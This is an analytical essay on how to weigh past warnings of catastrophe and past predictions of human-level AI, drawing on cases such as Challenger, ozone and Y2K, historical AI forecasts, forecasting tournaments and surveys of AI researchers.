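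Managers had very little time to act before the space shuttle Challenger disaster. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers that their rubber seals could fail and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

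Such cases show that institutions can dismiss well-founded warnings. But a list of them leaves out engineers who objected to launches that went well, so it is biased in the opposite direction from Mueller's list.

### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that fails because people act on it a "suicidal prophecy". For example, a warning that a dam will break may lead its operator to lower the water, and the dam then holds. Anyone whose prediction of disaster failed can claim to have prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence of what would have happened without the warning.

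In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting gases and production had grown by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Sunburn-causing ultraviolet radiation more than doubled in northern summers. The 3% growth rate is the weakest assumption, since companies might have switched to other gases anyway. But slower growth would mostly have delayed the damage, and scientists have confirmed the chemistry in the laboratory and in the atmosphere.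 Hansen and Tickner included ozone depletion in their list because critics had called it a false alarm, and it is one of the 28 cases they judged real.

The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some people warned that power grids and banks would fail on 1 January. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong.

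Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain to prepare for the Y2K bug, but they had no obvious wave of failures. In the United States, an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had made no repairs. On the first working day of January 2000, the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly as many as on a normal day.

This is only a partial test, because Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. A small business could also wait for something to break and then fix it, which is harder for a bank. The fault was real. In Sheffield, it caused a hospital computer to miscalculate women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. The warnings of general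 collapse were probably exaggerated, but that doesn't mean the repairs were a waste of money.

Warnings about nuclear war are harder to judge than either earlier case. Nobody has a reliable model of what leaders would have done without the warnings, and nobody can compare our world with one where they were ignored.

### Panics over new media

Critics of AI warnings often compare them with past fears about novels, radio and television. The psychologist Amy Orben describes such fears in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One example is an American paediatrician's 1941 report that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

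Orben describes a four-stage cycle. People worry about a new technology, usually because of its effect on the young. Politicians then ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the previous technology. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology appears and attention shifts to it, as it did from radio to television, then to video games and social media.

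Orben complains that the research was too slow to settle the questions each panic raised, so this history does not establish a series of false alarms, though people sometimes cite it as one. Counting each panic as a failed prediction treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, a mistake Hansen and Tickner criticize in discussing their unsettled cases. Orben's account is better evidence about how people react to new technology than about whether the technology is dangerous.

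### How much a warning should change one's mind

Warnings can be mostly wrong and still be worth listening to. Suppose scientists suspect 1,000 possible harms, of which 1% are real, and people warn about 80% of the real harms and 10% of the rest.

Suppose forecasters assess 1,000 possible harms, 10 of which will happen. They warn about 8 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only 8 of their 107 warnings, or about 7%, are correct. The warnings are still informative, because a harm's chance of happening rises from 1% to about 7% with a warning and falls to about 0.2% without one. A journalist who looked back at the 99 false alarms might miss this and conclude that the warnings were worthless. Someone who gave every flagged harm a 7% chance would be well calibrated, even though 99 of the 107 never happened.

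The result depends heavily on the assumed share of suspected harms that are real. If 10% are real, the same warners are right 47% of the time. If about 15% are real, they are right 58% of the time, the rate in Mazur's sample. So a higher success rate does not prove better judgement, because the warners may be working in a field with more real dangers.

A second warning is strong additional evidence if it is independent. In the original example, if someone else with the same accuracy separately flags the same harm, the chance that it is real rises from 7% to about 39%. If the second person is only repeating the first person's article, the chance stays at 7%.

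### Which past cases AI belongs with

To apply these cases to AI, a reader has to choose a reference class of past warnings, and that choice can determine the conclusion. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". But people seldom call a warning a panic if it proved correct, as Boisjoly's did, so the share of correct warnings among past "panics" will be near zero however often warnings in general prove correct.

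Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* compares AI with nine earlier technologies that needed regulation, from the printing press to recombinant DNA and automated trading. None wiped out humanity, which is reassuring, but nine cases are too few to rule out a 10% risk. If each technology had independently carried a 10% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have had about a 39% chance of surviving all nine.

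Another critique, an article from the Social Science Research Council, compares AI scenarios with religious prophecies in which a corrupt world receives a warning, suffers and comes close to destruction. The resemblance may explain why such scenarios appeal to people, but it doesn't show that they are false, since a true warning about a large asteroid could have the same plot.

Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, points out that apocalyptic fears have also come from science. The ancient Stoics believed that worlds regularly end in catastrophe, and after Newton, astronomers worried that the planets' orbits might be unstable. Their worry had some basis. Laskar and Gastineau (2009) ran about 2,500 simulations of the solar system, and in about 1% of them Mercury's orbit became so stretched that it could collide with Venus or the Sun. But this took billions of years,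 so anyone who demanded urgent action in 1700 would have been alarmist, even though the danger was real.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* suggests a more useful precedent. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and cause extinction. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others took the possibility seriously, and before the first test in 1945 they ruled it out by calculating that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it.

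AI researchers probably could not do the same, because they have no equations for what a superintelligent system would want or do. Even good physicists can miss something. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

People who fear AI often use a reference class that gives a much higher probability of disaster. They compare superintelligent AI to humans, whose arrival in Australia and the Americas was followed by the disappearance of most large mammals there. This comparison assumes that AI would be a rival with its own aims, while Persuasion's list treats it as a tool. Because the two sides disagree about which it would be, neither can settle the argument by choosing a reference class.

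A reader who is unsure whether AI is more like earlier technologies or a rival species can give some weight to both comparisons. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1% under the first and 50% under the second. Someone who gives the second a weight of 10% gets an overall risk of about 5%, while someone who gives it 1% gets about 0.6%. These two people could agree about every past case and still reach estimates that differ about eightfold. Their estimates depend much more on the weight they give the rival-species comparison than on whether ordinary technologies carry a risk of 0.1% or 0.01%.

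Some people prefer to start from the fact that humans have never gone extinct. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. They concluded that it is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.07% a decade. This is far below Evan Hubinger's 10%, but it does not measure the risk from AI, which did not exist for almost all of that time.

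A further problem with using the past is that survivors' records can't include their own extinction. Imagine a thousand planets that each face a danger with a 50% chance of killing everyone. On the 500 or so that survive, historians can truthfully write that every prediction of extinction has failed. Historians on surviving planets where the chance was only 1% would write the same thing.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival. This disagreement matters for Russell's prediction, because nobody could have lived to see it come true. It matters much less for most of Mueller's examples. Survivors could have recorded a third world war or the collapse of European civilization, so the failure of those predictions does count against the people who made them.

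Survivors can also record near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a malfunction. Historians still disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war, because others would have had to make further decisions before the Soviet Union launched anything.

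## Dated predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2012

People who doubt current predictions of human-level AI often say that experts have been promising it within twenty years since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala tested this claim on a large collection of old predictions. They concluded that experts and laypeople both tended to predict dates about twenty years away, and that neither group deserved much trust. Their comparison of the two groups rested on a spreadsheet error, and later work on the same collection reached more mixed conclusions.

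### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the predictions for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of them about when a machine with roughly human abilities would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the year a speaker gave even odds, the midpoint if the speaker gave a range, and the median expert's date for a group of experts. Some speakers had dated only a superintelligence or an AI slightly below human level. He left those dates unchanged because there were about as many of one kind as the other. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong disowned one entry, his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207.

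The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped, and thought recent predictions probably had the same errors as the failed ones. They had expected this because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever had such feedback.

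Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each speaker arrived at a date. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant that the speaker relied on an expert's intuition, his own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who asked researchers for their opinions could count as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

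Armstrong then compared the predictions of people in different occupations. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on AGI rather than on narrower kinds of AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

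Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, which is hard to reconcile with the original finding that it made no difference who made the prediction.

### "Within thirty years", coded twice

AI Impacts edited the collection and describes the result in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person made less than ten years apart. It also removed some entries that were not about general AI and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 before and after these changes.

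They also coded the predictions differently, recording up to two dates for each. The first is the earliest year by which the speaker implies that AI will more likely than not exist. The second is the latest year by which the speaker implies that it probably still won't exist. A prediction of "not before 2080" has only the second date.

The phrase "within thirty years" shows how much the choice matters. Armstrong found it hard to code because it could be a range or a deadline, so he read the surrounding text to decide. The table is based on someone saying it in 2000.

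| Statement | Armstrong's date | AI Impacts: probably here by | AI Impacts: probably not here by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | 2015 if a range, 2030 if a deadline | 2030 | No date |
| "In about thirty years" | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| "Not within thirty years" | No stated rule | No date | 2030 |

The speaker may have had an earlier date in mind than any of these. If he was 90% sure of AI within thirty years and thought it equally likely to arrive in each year until it did, he gave it even odds of arriving by about 2009. AI Impacts acknowledges that its first date can be much too late in such cases. If someone said that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000, the collection would list the prediction under 3000.

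Armstrong's midpoint rule has a different weakness. It can create twenty-year predictions that nobody made. If someone said "within forty years" and Armstrong read it as a range, he recorded the prediction as twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala do not say how many of the 34 predictions in the 16-to-25-year band arose this way.

Under AI Impacts' coding, the median first date is 2037 and the median second date is 2033. In predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers still expected AI sooner than other AI researchers did, with a median first date of 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 others.

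### What a steady horizon says about accuracy

All fifteen predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong. Any prediction whose deadline passes before human-level AI exists has failed, so the success rate would be zero until the day the first such AI arrived, even if many of the remaining predictions were excellent.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the resemblance between failed predictions and the whole collection is also weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sotala thought. Short predictions fail first, because long ones have not yet come due. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions have failed. Half of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all twelve. So if people keep predicting the same distances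 ahead, the failed predictions should be shorter on average than the whole set. If the two sets look alike, later predictors have probably been choosing shorter horizons than earlier ones, which means that the new predictions differ from the old.

It is better to compare old and new predictions directly. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The exception was a group of six from before 1980, which all predicted human-level AI in less than thirty years, the median for the whole collection. Six predictions would all fall below the median by chance one time in 64.

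There is only weak evidence that forecasters ignored what happened between 1985 and 2010, though it is reasonable to suspect this if people typically gave similar horizons in both years. Different people were speaking in the two periods, and a forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any given year should give the same horizon each time. AI Impacts sees weak evidence that people tend to predict AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

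Forecasters disagree so widely, sometimes by a century, that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that the predictions may still be informative as a group, because early and late errors can partly cancel out. Nobody can check this yet, because the median date in the original collection was 2030, so at least half of its predictions had not come due by October 2026.

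### Predicting AI just in time

Another popular theory is that people predict a wonderful technology for the last years of their own lives, when it could still save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would transfer their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates matched the years they would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces this story to Kelly, who heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks and reported that the data no longer existed.

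Predictions of human-level AI do not seem to follow the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) placed AI within five years of the speaker's expected death. Even those 12 may be mostly chance, since about nine would have fallen in that window if all 55 dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the speaker's expected death to thirty years after.

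AI Impacts tested the idea in another way. If people tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their lives, older people would give much shorter horizons. A thirty-year-old might say fifty years, and a seventy-year-old might say ten. In the edited collection of predictions, the correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, practically zero. The law may still hold for predictions of mind uploading, because uploading is a more direct way to avoid death than building human-level AI.

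### Who chooses to name a date

AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven surveys or sets of interviews of roughly similar people. The median survey date was later than the statements suggested in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years. It was two years earlier in one case and within the range the statements suggested in the other three. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. The comparison is rough, but the true gap could well be larger, because survey respondents often named the year by which they thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, while people making public statements may have named a later year that happened to be under discussion.

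The most likely explanation is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so. Someone who expects it in ten years may write a book to warn or excite the public, and a publisher may want to print it, while someone who expects it in 150 years will probably write about something else. Even in a book about life in 2050, an author who expects AI by then will mention it, but one who expects it in 2080 may not, and anyone who later collects predictions would then find only the first author's.

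Collectors can add bias through their choice of which predictions to include. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

Surveys avoid much of this bias because they ask everyone the same question, including people with nothing exciting to say. But career choice can still bias the results. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to study it, and that the most hopeful are more likely to work on AGI. That could explain why AGI researchers predict human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers do. AGI researchers might also know something the others don't, and AI Impacts admits that its data can't rule this out.

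The predictions in the collection also came mostly from a small circle of people. In 2016, Muehlhauser looked up the original sources of many famous AI predictions and found that about 70% of the 65 entries came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. If many of these people had read one another's work, their predictions were not independent, and their agreement on twenty-odd years is weaker evidence of what experts in general thought.

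### What Simon, Minsky and Good predicted

Many people know early AI predictions from a few quotations, some of which are misleading without context. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) revisits a lecture that Herbert Simon wrote with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. In it Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics found beautiful. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

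Simon is better known for claiming in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, quotes the sentence alone and dates it to 1965. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, where Simon says that the division of labour will follow comparative advantage. People would keep the jobs in which machines had the least relative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with customers face to face and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI.

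The context makes clear that Simon was not predicting the end of human work, as readers of the sentence alone may assume. But he wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any work by 1980, and taken literally that was badly wrong. He could believe this and still expect people to keep their jobs, because comparative advantage can leave people in work even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but drives an excavator only twice as fast. While such machines are scarce, their owner will use them for the accounts and hire people to drive.

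Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, has a stronger defence. In 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach which quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Errors elsewhere in the article give more reason to doubt it. Darrach misspelled the name of the article's main subject, a robot called Shakey, throughout, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that, with the right equipment and some basic programming, Shakey could explore the moon for months without further direction from the earth, when in fact it could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach is one of the people whose predictions Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert authority" in their spreadsheet.

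Minsky made a bold prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no instance of Minsky giving that range before 1981, so it may not reflect what Minsky thought in 1970.

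The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates repeatedly, which makes it possible to see how he changed his mind.

| Year | Good's prediction | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 13–30 |
| 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science in 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work, more likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
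| 1970 | The same kind of machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 14–34 |

In the first prediction, he assumed that people would build such a brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved fifteen years later, from 1979 to 1994. This was a reasonable response to slow progress, although critics could call it moving the deadline, and he should have moved it much further. The 1965 statement may not have been the sudden loss of confidence it looks like, since a man who expects a machine in 1978 can consistently say that it will probably exist by 2000.

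### How far "always twenty years" is true

The best evidence against the saying is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported the results in Nature in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Of the participants, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, fifty years after the poll, so the most popular answer was correct.

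Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the poll's median answer was fifty years, while most later surveys gave thirty to forty. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, these researchers were far less optimistic than the six people whose public predictions from before 1980 are in the edited collection, and there were about ten times as many of them. Counting a poll as one prediction, as the original collection did with some surveys, gives dozens of researchers the same weight as a single remark by Simon.

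The participants also considered the risk that intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie and McCarthy were among ten researchers who met at Lake Como that year to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell (2023) argues that the ten foresaw risks but put off acting on them, and were disingenuous in claiming that it was too early to speculate. Whatever their motives, expecting human-level AI to be far off made it easier to delay action.

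After about 1973, few experts said that human-level AI might arrive soon. Muehlhauser reports that Wang and Potter's search found only three predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Companies and investors were excited about AI in the early 1980s, but mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers, who had learned from the mistakes of the 1950s and 1960s, warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

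Some researchers had been cautious from the start. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 conference that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser suspects that others shared Shannon's doubts but had less reason to publish them than Simon and Minsky had to publish optimistic predictions.

The saying therefore fits some of the founders and many of the AGI researchers and futurists who named dates in the 2000s. It does not fit AI researchers in general, most of whom never published a date. Even in a collection that favours early predictions, only about a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If an AGI researcher promises human-level AI in twenty years, a sceptic can fairly reply that AGI researchers have tended to say so. That reply is much weaker if the same date is the median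 answer in a large survey of AI researchers, of the kind that began in 2016.

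## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

Participants in forecasting tournaments and expert surveys all answer the same questions, and enough time has passed to check the early answers from several of these exercises. On AI benchmarks, the cautious forecasters have done worse than the bold ones.

### Tetlock's political experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, they gave him more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who knew nothing and gave each answer a probability of one third. Predicting that the recent trend would continue was usually more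 accurate, and formal statistical models were much more accurate. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields.

Tetlock also asked the experts how they thought, and sorted them using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and trust none of them completely. The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialities, perhaps because extra knowledge gave them more ways to defend the big idea. They occasionally foresaw something dramatic that the foxes missed, but they also raised many false alarms.

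Tetlock found that experts whom journalists often consulted tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than obscure ones. Fame may not be the cause, since reporters probably prefer people who tell a simple story without hesitating. Allan Mazur, by contrast, found that press coverage of health warnings was unrelated to whether they were true.

Some people who warn of extinction are hedgehogs, who rest everything on a single argument. So are critics who answer every warning by saying that past panics came to nothing.

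In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and two other colleagues published a follow-up, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered two things that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined faster over time on borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but a single nuclear war before then would have erased it.

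### A tournament about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. They next moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. For questions too far in the future to check, the organisers rewarded agreement through reciprocal scoring.

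Carissa Véliz quoted a 0.38% chance of extinction from this tournament, but that is the median of the superforecasters alone. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%, and the AI experts put it at 12%.

Months of paid argument barely changed either group's forecasts. If both groups were reasoning well and respected each other's judgement, hearing each other's evidence should have brought them closer together. One possible explanation is selection. The tournament's report found that about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The superforecasters may also have relied on habits that work well for questions a year or two ahead, such as starting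 from the base rate and expecting little change.

The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues report that at the end of the project the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best of these questions to close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about this century, though. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, not far from the worried group's 40%.

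### When the near-term questions came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

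| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Each row favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats one surge in language models as four separate tests, so the combined evidence is probably much closer to the ratio for a single row.

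Over all 38 questions, however, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. They also overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. One interpretation is that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that this expectation happened to be right for AI.

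As in Tetlock's study, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

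The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose view of the long-term risks to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various dangers by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result therefore doesn't support preferring the 0.38% estimate because it came from superforecasters, or the 3% estimate because the experts did better on AI benchmarks.

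That result does not show that accuracy and good judgement about risk are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill and only a few of them concerned AI. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

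### Fast on benchmarks, slow elsewhere

An older tournament on Metaculus complicates the idea that forecasters underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 and offered prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias.

Each forecast was a probability curve over a range of numbers, so Prieto could check where on the curve the true value landed. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should land in the upper half about as often as in the lower half. Across all the questions, he found no sign of bias. But the forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though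 chance could explain that error.

Prieto doubts that some of these other measures are good indicators of AI progress. One counted the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a six-month count of papers may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the results don't show how well forecasters do today.

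Metaculus's combined forecast did only modestly better than treating every value in the range as equally likely. That baseline scores zero on the site's version of the logarithmic score, where higher is better. The combined forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. About 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. The true value fell below their tenth percentile more often than between their tenth and fiftieth.

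A person can therefore underestimate how well AI will score on a test and overestimate what will follow from that score, so critics and enthusiasts can each welcome half of Prieto's result.

### What researchers expected, and when it happened

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will reach particular milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 and 2022 answers against events up to 2023. The table shows some of the 32 milestones, with the year by which the median respondent gave each a 50% chance of being reached. The last row updates his list.

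| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer well when no answer is definitely correct | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
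| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025, by a developer's account |

Alexander thought the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey had done astonishingly well. By his count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the range they had thought likely.

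The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than their median dates and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Three had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, met five more that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

The tally of nine milestones early and none late is too harsh on the respondents. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. It is fairer to compare the number that arrived with the number respondents should have expected. If they gave each of the roughly 29 open milestones a 10% chance of arriving within the year, about three should have arrived, but six did. Five of those came from a single product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five.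 The three milestones that respondents placed in the future after they had already happened are harder to excuse, and evidently many people who publish on AI do not follow all of it.

Since Alexander wrote, a result on the Putnam competition has made the 2022 group's forecast look more accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. DeepSeek did its own testing, on problems that had been public for a year, so the 2025 date is provisional. If it stands, the 2016 median of 2051, which must have seemed sober at the time, was 26 years too late, and the 2022 median was two years too late.

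Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, a few for an easy task and fifty for a hard one, whatever year it is. If so, the predicted dates should have been six years later in the second survey than in the first. If respondents had specific dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates should not have changed. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

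### The date for human-level AI moves closer

By contrast, the headline forecast has moved earlier in each round. It is the year by which high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) has even odds of arriving. The dates below come from Portfolio's account of the newest edition.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
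| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

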